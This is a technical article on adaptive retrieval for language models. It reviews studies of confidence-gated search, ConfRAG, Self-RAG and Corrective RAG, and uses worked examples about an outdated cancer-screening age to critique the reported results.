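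The method still depends on the model's confidence in its memory. In the screening example, suppose the direct answer is 50, the retrieved answer is 45, and the binding margin is 1.8 in favour of 45. These invented probabilities show how overconfidence could change the choice:

| Probability of 50 without passages | Probability of 45 without passages | Prior margin | Trust score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
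| 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.2 | −1.3 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.6 | −3.7 | 50 |

The passages support 45 equally well in both rows, but in the second the model's confidence in 50 is so high that TrustMargin keeps the outdated answer. The binding margin would have to exceed 6.2 to reverse the choice. A lower threshold would also help, but it would let more wrong documents override correct memories. Xu and colleagues did not test domain-tuned models, so a developer would need to check the threshold on questions from the model's domain, including some with outdated documents.

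## Retrieval triggered by the model's own confidence

Searching only when the model seems unsure saves time and keeps out distracting passages, but an overconfident model may never trigger the search that would have corrected it. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a general model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on specialist medical questions, where retrieval helped most. That result is a good reason not to trust an untested confidence trigger, but it is weaker evidence about overconfidence. Other studies have found confidence useful for deciding when to search if retrieved passages often do harm.

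### The gate as an algorithm

She and colleagues' gate works on multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. The model answers without documents, and the software reads the probability of each option from the first token of the answer.
2. The software subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. The difference is called the margin.
3. If the margin is at or above a threshold, the system returns the answer.
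4. If the margin is below the threshold, the system retrieves five documents, places them before the question and returns the model's new answer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and the question about colorectal cancer screening has four options. These invented probabilities show how two models with the same outdated belief can fare differently:

| Model | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
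| Unsure | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.25 | Searches |
| Overconfident | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.85 | Answers 50 |

Both models assign the highest probability to 50, but only the less confident one triggers a search and retrieves the current guideline. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would make the second model search too, but it would also trigger searches for most of the questions that model already answers correctly.

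### Predicting errors and predicting benefits

A gate can try to predict whether the model's first answer is wrong, or whether retrieval would improve it. Most studies measure the first, but a search is useful only if retrieval improves the answer. On the specialist test, She and colleagues' model got 426 of 500 questions wrong without documents, and retrieval corrected 66 of them. A gate that detected every error would catch all 66, but its other 360 searches would leave the answer wrong. An imperfect gate can do worse, because most of the errors it detects may be ones that retrieval cannot correct.

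Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, express this as a formula. Let D(q) be +1 if retrieval corrects the answer to question q, −1 if it spoils a right answer, and 0 if it changes nothing. Let S be the set of questions for which the gate searches. Compared with a system that searches for the same number of questions chosen at random, the gate's advantage is:

accuracy(gate) − accuracy(random) = Cov(1[q ∈ S], D(q))

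The gate therefore beats random choice only if the questions it selects gain more from retrieval than the average question does. Better calibration does not help by itself. If a correction rescales the confidence scores without changing their order, a developer who resets the threshold gets the same decisions as before, and Dong and colleagues confirmed this in all 50 cases they checked. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) adds that calibrated confidence can show how risky it is to answer now, but not how much another search would help. A correction fitted before any retrieval also went out of date, and after a third search it was worse than raw confidence for all three models tested.

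There is also a limit to what any gate can gain. A perfect gate is right whenever either the first answer or the retrieved answer is right. Its advantage over the better of two fixed rules, always searching and never searching, therefore equals the smaller of two rates: the share of answers that retrieval corrects and the share that it spoils. Dong and colleagues measured both rates for two general models on TriviaQA with five passages:

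| Model and source of passages | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with passages | Corrected | Spoiled | Most a perfect gate could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, small pool for each question | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 3.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 3.5 million Wikipedia passages | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B, 3.5 million Wikipedia passages | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 9.2 points |

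The first two rows use the same model and questions, so only the source of the passages explains the difference in how much a gate could help. With an average of up to two passages per question, the confidence gate beat the best fixed rule by 5.1 points on Wikipedia and by 1.1 points with the small pools.

A model's confidence can help a system decide whether to search, but it is almost useless for deciding whether to retrieve one passage or five. Across the seven main settings, low confidence distinguished questions that a first passage would help from those it would harm with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the choice between one passage and five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

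### Three medical tests of increasing difficulty

She and her colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: MedQA; the medical part of MMLU-Pro, which covers health and biology more broadly; and MedXpertQA, which has specialist questions with ten options. The last column shows the result of applying Dong and colleagues' limit to the counts of helped and harmed questions.

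| Test | Without search | Always search | AUROC of margin | Helped / harmed | Most a perfect gate could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 | 23 / 17 | 3.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 | 11 / 13 | 2.2 points |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 | 66 / 13 | 2.6 points |

On the two easier tests, the margin identified likely errors well, but retrieval made little difference. On MedXpertQA, retrieval added 11.2 points, but the margin was no better than chance at identifying errors. She et al. call this a paradox.

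Other measures of confidence did no better. On 200 MedXpertQA questions, the highest option probability, the margin, the entropy (how widely the probability is spread) and the model's own rating of its certainty from 1 to 5 all had an AUROC of about 0.39. The fifth measure, how often five new samples agreed with the original answer, had an AUROC of 0.522. Repeated sampling can reveal an error only if the answer varies, and according to She and colleagues, the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

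Attempts to repair the margin by reversing it, stretching its ranks, weighting questions by their resemblance to MedQA, and combining these methods gave an AUROC of at most 0.507. Reversing the margin and stretching its ranks had almost no chance of working, because reversal turns an AUROC of 0.506 into 0.494 and any adjustment that keeps the order leaves it at 0.506. With every version of the signal, the most accurate threshold was the one that triggered a search for every question.

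Finally, they asked five much larger general models to state their confidence on 200 questions per test:

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
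| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

The first three models repeat the pattern. For DeepSeek and Kimi, stated confidence was already close to useless on MedQA, so the difficulty of the specialist questions cannot fully explain the pattern. The MedQA figures are imprecise because DeepSeek got only eight questions wrong. She and colleagues report no retrieval results for these five models, so this part of the study does not show that confidence failed where retrieval helped.

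### How much the medical result supports

None of the six models had medical fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that general models can assess their own specialist knowledge poorly, but not whether medical fine-tuning would make this better or worse.

All 10,000 documents came from the MedQA training set, so they matched MedQA well and MedXpertQA poorly, yet the gain was largest on MedXpertQA. Some of MedXpertQA's specialist questions may have overlapped with the MedQA material, or seeing exam text may have helped the model in some other way. A control with random documents would have separated these explanations. Kim and colleagues did find that retrieval can help on MedXpertQA. Ordinary retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 13.6% to 17.9%, and filtering the passages and rewriting the queries raised it to 21.8%.

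Several of She and colleagues' numbers are inconsistent with one another. Their tables give the margin's AUROC on MedXpertQA as 0.506, 0.45 and 0.391, the last from the 200-question sample. With so few right answers, a useless signal could score anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.57 on 500 questions, and from 0.39 to 0.61 on 200. All three values are therefore compatible with no signal, and they are weak evidence for the claim that higher confidence went with wrong answers. The counts of helped and harmed questions imply accuracy changes of +1.2, −0.4 and +10.6 points, while the reported changes are +2.4, −1.4 and +11.2. The gain on MedXpertQA is large either way, but the small changes on the other tests could easily be chance.

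Another inconsistency affects the main claim, that gating captures almost none of the gain from retrieval. On the 200-question sample, the gated system scored between 17.5% and 19.0%, compared with 27.0% for always searching. She and colleagues say they report the best threshold, but their range of thresholds includes one that always searches, so the best gated score should have been at least 27.0%. The low scores must come from a threshold that skipped many searches.

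A confidence gate could also have helped little on MedXpertQA. The model answered only 74 of the 500 questions correctly without documents, and retrieval spoiled 13 of those answers. Even if the model's confidence had been perfect, always searching would have been close to the best policy. The danger is that a developer picks a threshold on a test like MedQA and then uses it on specialist questions, where skipping searches lowers accuracy. The study did not test that transfer or report the model's average margin on MedXpertQA, which would help show whether the model was overconfident. A model that is equally unsure about everything also has an AUROC of 0.5, but its gate would search almost every time and lose very little accuracy.

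### Thirty-five methods on general questions

Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, give a more favourable account of gating. They compared eight published systems with 27 simpler uncertainty scores, all using the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a small classifier on each score to choose when to search. The table shows the best simple score for each set of 500 questions:

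| Questions | Never search | Always search | Best simple gate | Share searched by that gate | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 81% | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 96% | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 28% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 98% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 99% | 46.0% |
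| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 99% | 16.4% |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that using simple scores to decide when to search consistently beats always searching. On four of the six datasets, however, the best gate searched for at least 96% of questions, so it was nearly the same as always searching. Picking the best of 27 scores after seeing the results also makes the gate look better than it is. The gate clearly succeeded on TriviaQA, where the model already knew most of the answers and always searching made it worse. There, the gate improved accuracy while skipping 72% of searches.

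In the comparison, simple gates usually did about as well as complicated ones and needed at most two model calls per question. DRAGIN, which checks for uncertain words while the model writes, called the model four to six times per question, and one version of Rowen, which compares answers across languages and models, called it 53 to 80 times. The exception was 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. Systems that searched repeatedly reached about 45% on it, against 38.4% for the best simple gate.

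When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained a gate on one set of questions and used it on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the gate's ability to detect what the model knew fell much more. Answer accuracy fell less partly because transferred gates tended to trigger more searches, and searching unnecessarily is a safer error than failing to search when needed.

### A gate that needs no training

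Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, describe a cheaper gate called TARG. The model drafts the first 20 tokens of an answer without documents, and the software calculates how uncertain it was. One version of the score uses the gap g between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two likeliest tokens at each step:

U = (1/20) × Σ exp(−g / 3)

A tie between two tokens adds 1 to the sum, and a gap of 6 adds about 0.14. The system searches if U is above a threshold. Other versions use entropy or the disagreement between five short drafts. The method assumes what Wang, Wei and Ling call usefulness calibration, which means that, on average, retrieval helps above some threshold and does not help below it.

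The tests used two general instruction-tuned models. Always searching lowered accuracy in most cases, and on TriviaQA it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 80.8% to 67.6%. With the gate, the model scored 83.8%, a gain of 3.0 points over not searching, but the gate searched for only 0.1% of questions. Those searches can account for at most 0.1 points of the gain, so the other 2.9 must come from some other difference between the runs. The same problem affects results that look more plausible. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.0 points when the gate searched for 12.4% of questions. With a different search model, it gained 2.6 points while the gate searched for only 0.2%.

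These results show that constant retrieval can do serious harm when passages are poor, but they don't show that TARG selects the right questions. In a separate check that supports the margin score itself, Wang, Wei and Ling sorted questions by that score and found that the models' accuracy without documents fell steadily as uncertainty rose.

### Mathematics problems solved without a search

In some systems, the model itself requests a search while it reasons. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. The prompt told the model that it could write a query between special tags if it needed a formula, a definition or a similar problem. When it did, the software paused the model, ran the search, inserted the result and let the model continue.

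| Test | Reasoning only | One search before reasoning | Search on request | Problems searched | Accuracy when the model did not search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 7.0% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% | 38.8% | 63.7% |

Shakya and colleagues take the high accuracy without a search as a sign that the model knows when it can manage alone. The model did search more often on harder problems, from 14.0% of the easiest MATH-500 problems to 60.4% of the hardest, but this also means that the problems it answered without searching were easier. Its 63.7% accuracy on those problems therefore can't be fairly compared with the 44.2% on the whole test. A fair comparison would use the reasoning-only accuracy on the same problems.

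The retrieved text seems to have contributed little. Among the MATH-500 problems where the model searched, the new method solved 25 that reasoning alone had missed and missed 25 that reasoning alone had solved. The overall improvement of 6.4 points must therefore have come from problems where the model did not search, perhaps because the new prompt changed how it reasoned. The study gives better evidence that a model's choice to search indicates a hard problem than that searching helps solve it.

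### ConfRAG: training the model to report uncertainty

These gates use the model's confidence without adjusting it. In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first train the model to report uncertainty and then use its reply as the gate. They had found that stated confidence was too high to use directly. When Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, reported 80% confidence on CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval systems, it was right only 33% of the time.

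Huang, Xu and colleagues tuned their model, ConfQA, on 3,000 simple questions about facts in DBPedia, a public database drawn from Wikipedia. The questions are split equally among popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects. Llama-3.1-70B answers each question, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, compares the answer with the truth. The training label is the correct answer if Llama-3.1-70B was right, and "I am unsure about the answer" if it was wrong. The system prompt, in training and in use, includes "Answer only if you are confident". The full system searches whenever ConfQA responds that it is unsure.

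| Test | Original model: right / no answer / wrong | ConfQA: right / no answer / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 52.0 / 22.0 / 26.0% | 31.5 / 63.3 / 5.2% |
| IMDb (films) | 44.8 / 34.2 / 21.0% | 32.5 / 63.3 / 4.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure details) | 20.0 / 44.1 / 35.9% | 4.9 / 93.1 / 2.1% |
| CRAG | 58.7 / 15.6 / 25.7% | 39.4 / 56.2 / 4.4% |

Training on one kind of fact generalised to the other tests, and the share of wrong answers fell to about 5% or less. However, ConfQA also withholds many answers it could have given correctly, including about a third of those on CRAG. When a search system can look up the withheld answers, most of them lead only to extra searches. The prompt alone was not enough, since the original model's share of wrong answers on DBPedia stayed at about 26% with the same instruction.

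The paper's headline accuracy of over 95% assumes a perfect search system. With real searches, ConfRAG scored 62.3% on CRAG, compared with 61.1% for always searching, and cut the median response time from 1.90 to 1.28 seconds. On SimpleQA, it scored 77.2%, compared with 78.1% for always searching, and saved only a tenth of a second because ConfQA gave confident answers to so few questions that nearly all still required a search. ConfRAG was therefore about as accurate as constant retrieval, and it saved time where the model could answer a fair share of the questions itself.

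Huang, Xu and colleagues report that 75.8% of searches on DBPedia were needed and that the gate caught 90.2% of the questions that needed a search. They estimated both figures from totals, without matching individual questions. The 75.8% figure is based on the assumption that every question the original model failed was among those searched. If ConfQA's remaining wrong answers were also on questions the original model had failed, about 68% of searches would have been needed.

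In one of their control experiments, they trained the same model on the same questions but always used the correct answer as the label, even for questions the model could not answer beforehand. With the cautious prompt, this version declined to answer only 2.8% of DBPedia questions and got 49.2% wrong. On SimpleQA it got 68.4% wrong. A gate that searched only when this model declined to answer would almost never search on DBPedia, although the model was wrong about half the time. A medical dataset of questions paired with correct answers has the same form, so fine-tuning on it could make a gate fail in the same way. This is an inference, because the experiment used a general model and general facts.

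### A test on domain-tuned models

Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, come closest to testing a gate on domain-tuned models. They tuned four general models with 7 to 9 billion weights on questions about scientific and technical documents. The AUROC of the models' token probabilities was between 0.65 and 0.81 both before and after tuning, so tuning did not destroy the signal. But the models learned very little from tuning. Their scores without documents rose by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a safeguard completely reversed the tuning of one model.

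A router for the tuned Llama model compared the model's confidence with a measure of how well the retrieved passages supported the answer. With the router, 68.4% of answers to the technical questions were correct, compared with 80.6% when the model always used retrieval. No router could have done much better than constant retrieval, because across 2,860 questions from two collections, each model had only 5 to 14 that it answered correctly from memory but incorrectly with retrieval.

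The setting strongly favoured retrieval, because another model wrote the questions from the passages containing the answers. But the models rarely answered correctly from memory even when the search missed the correct passage. They were also badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.48 and 0.72, but this was not the only reason gating was a poor choice, since even perfectly calibrated models would have gained almost nothing from it.

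### When a gate is safe and when to search every time

Always searching is the better default if retrieval rarely spoils a correct answer or if the model knows little about the subject. A commercial test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues shows that a gate can add little in such a case. Annotators rated the usefulness of answers to 1,659 real user questions from 0 to 1. The average was 0.736 with a web search for every question and 0.743 with a perfect gate. A real gate that searched for 42% of the questions scored 0.601.

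A gate is safer if the model already answers most questions correctly and retrieved passages often mislead it, as on TriviaQA with Wikipedia. A developer can check this by having the model answer a few hundred questions from the intended domain with and without retrieval, then counting how many answers retrieval improves and how many it worsens. The sample should include the hardest questions the system will face. She and colleagues suggest distrusting any gate whose AUROC on this sample is below 0.55, and searching by default until someone has tested the gate. A high AUROC is not sufficient, since it was 0.891 on MMLU-Pro, where retrieval had almost nothing to add.

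If the developer can search for only some questions, confidence is a reasonable way to choose them. When retrieval averaged half a passage per question, Dong and colleagues' gate beat random selection and every other fixed rule in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points.

Skipping searches does not always save time, because the model has to answer every question once before the gate can decide whether to search. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, that first answer took 107 milliseconds, while searching Wikipedia and answering from five passages took 201. The gate was faster than always reading five passages only if it skipped more than 53% of searches. It skipped 61%, and still beat fixed rules that took the same time by 4.4 points. With the small pools, it skipped only 19% and did 3.0 points worse. ConfRAG avoids the delay by starting the search while the model answers and cancelling it if the model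 is confident, but it has to start a search for every question.

Facts that change need a separate rule, because a model's confidence in an answer it learned in training does not drop when the answer becomes outdated. ConfRAG retrieves for any question about changing facts, regardless of the model's confidence.

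## How Self-RAG and Corrective RAG grade documents and answers

Besides setting a confidence threshold to control retrieval, a developer can train a model to judge whether to search, which passages are useful and whether an answer follows from them. Self-RAG (Asai and colleagues, 2023) trains the generator itself to make these judgements. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate, smaller model to grade documents. Both systems mostly beat ordinary RAG in their own tests, but each can return an overconfident answer. Self-RAG includes the generator's probability for its text in the answer's grade, and Corrective RAG doesn't grade the answer. Both teams used general models, so their results don't show how well the grading would work after domain tuning.

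### Four kinds of reflection token

Self-RAG adds special words, called reflection tokens, to the model's vocabulary. The model outputs them between its ordinary sentences, and the software around it acts on them.

| Token | What it judges | Possible values | What the judgement takes into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether a search would help | yes, no, continue with the earlier passage | Question and text so far |
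| IsRel | Whether a passage has useful information | relevant, irrelevant | Question and passage |
| IsSup | Whether the passage backs up the answer | fully, partially, no support | Question, passage and answer |
| IsUse | Whether the answer is a useful response | 1 to 5 | Question and answer |

None of the four measures whether the answer is true. IsSup compares the answer with one passage, so an outdated guideline can fully support an outdated answer. Asai and colleagues define IsUse as whether the response is helpful and informative, regardless of whether it is factual. A clear, direct answer that gives the outdated starting age of 50 for colorectal cancer screening could therefore earn a 5.

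### How the generator learns to write them

The judgements originally come from GPT-4. For each kind of token, Asai and colleagues gave GPT-4 sample instructions with their responses and asked for a label. For Retrieve, they asked GPT-4 whether finding documents on the web would help to produce a better response. They checked 20 labels of each kind by hand and agreed with 95% of those for retrieval and relevance, 90% for support and 80% for usefulness.

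Labelling a full training set with GPT-4 would have been expensive, so Self-RAG used about 4,000 to 19,000 GPT-4 labels of each kind to train a critic, a version of Llama 2 7B, to predict GPT-4's labels. On new examples, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels, 93.5% of support labels, 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels.

The critic then annotated about 146,000 general instructions and responses. Where it predicted that a search would help, the software retrieved passages and the critic graded them. The software inserted a relevant passage that at least partly supported the next sentence, together with its grades. Asai and colleagues then trained the generator, Llama 2 7B or 13B, to predict the responses and the tokens, excluding the text of the passages from the loss. After this training, the generator writes the tokens without the critic.

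Two details of this procedure affect how the generator uses its memory. The search query for a training example contained the correct response as well as the instruction, so the training passages were probably better than those a search using only the question would find. When no passage was both relevant and supportive, the software inserted one of the bad passages at random, marked it as bad, and kept the correct response. The generator then had to predict that response without help from the passage, which rewards answering from memory, much like the Einstein examples that Goyal and colleagues described. But the tokens mark these cases, so the model can learn to label an answer as unsupported while still giving it.

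### How the system chooses a sentence

When Self-RAG answers a question, it works through these steps for each sentence:

1. The generator assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" for Retrieve, given the question and the text so far.
2. If the share of "yes" exceeds a threshold, usually 0.2, the system retrieves five or ten passages.
3. For each passage separately, the generator grades its relevance, writes a candidate sentence, and grades that sentence for support and usefulness.
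4. The software scores the candidates, keeps the best two, and moves on to the next sentence. At the end, it returns the sequence with the highest score.
5. If the share of "yes" is too low, the generator writes the sentence without a passage and grades only its usefulness.

The score of a candidate, with the default weights, is:

score = p(text) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

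Here p(text) is the probability that the generator gives the sentence it writes. The other terms use the probabilities it gives to each possible rating token, not just the token it writes. Relevance is the probability of "relevant" as a share of the total for "relevant" and "irrelevant". Support is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported". Usefulness is the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities, with the ratings counted as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The score can therefore range from −0.5 to 3.5, and p(text) can contribute as much as relevance or support.

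The effect of p(text) depends on how the software combines token probabilities. Their product shrinks towards zero over a long sentence, so it would rarely affect the choice, whereas their average stays large. All the evaluation commands in the code that Asai and colleagues released turn on the generator's sequence score, so the term is in regular use.

A developer can change the weights without retraining the model, or apply a hard rule that discards any candidate with a "no support" token.

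### What Self-RAG achieved in 2023

The fairest comparison is with a version of Llama 2 that Asai and colleagues tuned on the same instructions and responses, but without passages or reflection tokens, and then gave retrieved passages at test time. Both models in this table have 7 billion weights:

| Test | Llama 2 tuned on the same data, with retrieval | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 48.7% | 54.9% |
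| TriviaQA | 57.3% | 66.4% |
| PubHealth (true or false health claims) | 64.3% | 72.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 65.8% | 67.3% |
| ASQA (long answers), citation precision | 5.0% | 66.9% |

Citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, improved far more than accuracy did. Self-RAG also beat ChatGPT without retrieval on PopQA and PubHealth, but not on TriviaQA or ARC-Challenge. These comparisons used models from 2023, and much stronger generators are now available.

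To find out which parts mattered, Asai and colleagues trained variants on 50,000 examples. Accuracy fell considerably when they left out either the passages or the reflection tokens during training. Always using only the top passage caused a large drop in performance on PopQA and ASQA, and removing the support grade from the score lowered performance on ASQA. They did not try removing p(text), so its effect on the results is unknown.

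They also tested how much each model relied on memory by counting how often its correct answers did not appear in the retrieved passages. This happened for 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers, compared with 15% to 20% for general instruction-tuned models such as Alpaca and Llama 2 Chat. Self-RAG's training seems to have increased its use of documents, but the count excludes wrong answers from memory, such as 50 for the screening age.

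Self-grading also cannot make up for missing evidence. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) asked the 7B version of Self-RAG for facts about people, places and works. Its answers were right 60.8% of the time when the two names in a fact often appeared together in Wikipedia, and 43.0% when they rarely did. Better search and summaries helped more than self-grading on the rare facts. Llama 2 7B Chat, without reflection tokens, scored 52.8% on them when Alam and colleagues searched with several phrasings of each relation and had GPT-4o mini summarise the results.

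### Where an overconfident answer can get through

Self-RAG's retrieval decision depends less on the generator's confidence than the gates tested by She, Dong and their colleagues do. The generator learns to produce the Retrieve token from the critic's labels, and the critic learned from GPT-4's labels, which were based only on the instruction and its response. No step tested whether the generator could answer the question, so two generators with very different knowledge would have learned from identical labels. ConfRAG, by contrast, labels each training question according to whether the model answered it correctly.

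One advantage is that a generator that strongly favors 50 as its answer may still trigger a search, because questions about guidelines resemble those for which GPT-4 recommended one. The low threshold also makes a search more likely, since the system skips it only if "no" has at least 80% of the probability. The drawback is that the token carries little information about gaps in the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning could also change the token's probabilities, whether or not it made the model more knowledgeable.

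If the system skips the search, the model answers from memory and its answer gets very little checking. There is no passage to grade for relevance or support, so the system can grade only the answer's usefulness, which doesn't measure whether it is true.

If the system does search, an overconfident answer can still win on points. Suppose one retrieved passage is the current screening guideline and another describes the different screening tests without giving a starting age. Beside the guideline, the generator writes a carefully qualified sentence that gives 45. Beside the other passage, it falls back on memory and writes, fluently, that screening starts at 50. These are invented scores:

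| Part of the score | "45", beside the guideline | "50", beside the article on tests |
|---|---|---|
| p(text) | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Support | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 × usefulness | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Total | 2.15 | 2.50 |

The system returns 50. On the grades alone, 45 would win by 2.00 to 1.55, but the generator's probability for its own words reverses the order. If the generator had assigned the remembered sentence a probability of only 0.55, that candidate would have scored 2.10 and narrowly lost.

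The example requires a large gap in p(text). Wording can explain part of the gap, because a stock phrase is more predictable than a qualified one. Part would also have to come from the model resisting the guideline, but in ClashEval the general models usually adopted the document's answer when it was correct. The example shows that the scoring rule allows this error, but it doesn't show that the error is common.

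A developer could double the weight on support, which would make 45 win by 2.95 to 2.75. When Asai and colleagues raised this weight, citation precision improved but the text became less fluent. A hard rule against unsupported sentences would also work here if "no support" were the most likely grade for the second candidate. Both remedies depend on the generator grading its own sentences accurately, and models can be biased towards their own answers.

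On the multiple-choice tests PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, Self-RAG combines the scores of all candidates that select the same option instead of choosing the single highest-scoring candidate. If the scores are added together, four unhelpful passages that each leave the generator answering 50 would outweigh the one current guideline by 10.0 to 2.15, even if the generator were only moderately confident.

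### Corrective RAG moves the document grade outside the generator

Corrective RAG always retrieves, so it cannot skip a search. Its grader is a version of T5-large, a language model with about 0.77 billion weights, which Yan and colleagues trained to score how relevant a passage is to a question. They took positive examples from PopQA, where each question comes with the title of the right Wikipedia article, and used other search results as negative examples. The scores for all the passages, usually ten, lead to one of three verdicts:

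| Verdict | Condition | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above an upper threshold | The relevant parts of the retrieved passages |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below a lower threshold | The relevant parts of pages from a web search |
| Ambiguous | Anything else | Both |

For the web search, ChatGPT rewrites the question as keywords, and the system prefers sources such as Wikipedia. The system cuts each document into strips of a few sentences, and the same grader scores each strip for relevance. The system discards the low-scoring strips and passes on the rest in their original order.

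Yan and colleagues first used the 7B generator from Self-RAG. With ordinary RAG and Corrective RAG, it answered without reflection-token scoring. The last row shows results for Self-RAG and Corrective RAG combined. The biography scores measure factual accuracy.

| Method | PopQA | Biographies | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
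| Corrective RAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Both | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

The external grader did better than the reflection tokens on three of the four tests. The gain over ordinary RAG on PubHealth probably overstates the benefit, because ordinary RAG scored 39.0%, which is worse than guessing on true-or-false claims and suggests that it had trouble with the answer format.

Most of the improvement on PopQA came from trimming the documents. Removing that step lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing any one of the three verdicts lowered it by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Adding web pages to ordinary RAG raised its accuracy by only 1.0 point.

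The grader judged the quality of the search results correctly for 84.3% of PopQA questions, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. But unlike ChatGPT, it had been trained on labels from PopQA. A developer using it on medical literature would need to test it there and probably retrain it.

An external grader of this kind helps when retrieval returns bad documents. If the search for the screening age returns only articles about other cancers, the grader can reject them all and trigger a web search, regardless of the generator's confidence in its memorized answer.

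Corrective RAG cannot help when the generator ignores a good document. Suppose the grader accepts the current guideline and trims it to the sentence that gives 45. Generating the answer is the algorithm's last step, so if the generator writes 50, nothing compares that answer with the sentence. Self-RAG's tokens would add a comparison, but the generator itself would make it. An external check of the finished answer would provide the comparison without relying on the generator.

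### A relevant passage may not be sufficient

A passage can be correctly graded as relevant and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer. This definition is strict. In the paper's example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

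Sufficiency also differs from support. A support grade needs a particular answer to compare with the text, whereas a sufficiency grade needs only the question and the context. Software can therefore check sufficiency before the generator has written anything. But a sufficient context can still be wrong, as these passages on the screening question show:

| Passage | Relevant | Sufficient | Answer is current |
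|---|---|---|---|
| Article comparing screening tests, with no starting age | Yes | No | – |
| 2016 recommendation to start at 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2021 recommendation to start at 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Corrective RAG's grader could accept all three passages. A sufficiency grader should reject the article on tests, the passage that allowed the model to answer from memory in the Self-RAG example. Neither grader would reject the 2016 recommendation.

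Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, was 93.0% accurate at labeling whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question. A simple rule that looked for the known correct answer in the text was 80.9% accurate. The test had only 115 cases, so the 93.0% figure could be off by about 5 points either way.

They then used these labels to separate search failures from generator failures. They tested general models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 2 27B, on three question sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of questions. Better retrieval alone would not have prevented every error, because the models also made mistakes when the context was sufficient. In those cases, they usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

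Reliance on memory is only one possible cause. In some cases the document disagreed with the benchmark's reference answer, and in others the model had the necessary facts but combined them incorrectly. In many cases, Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause.

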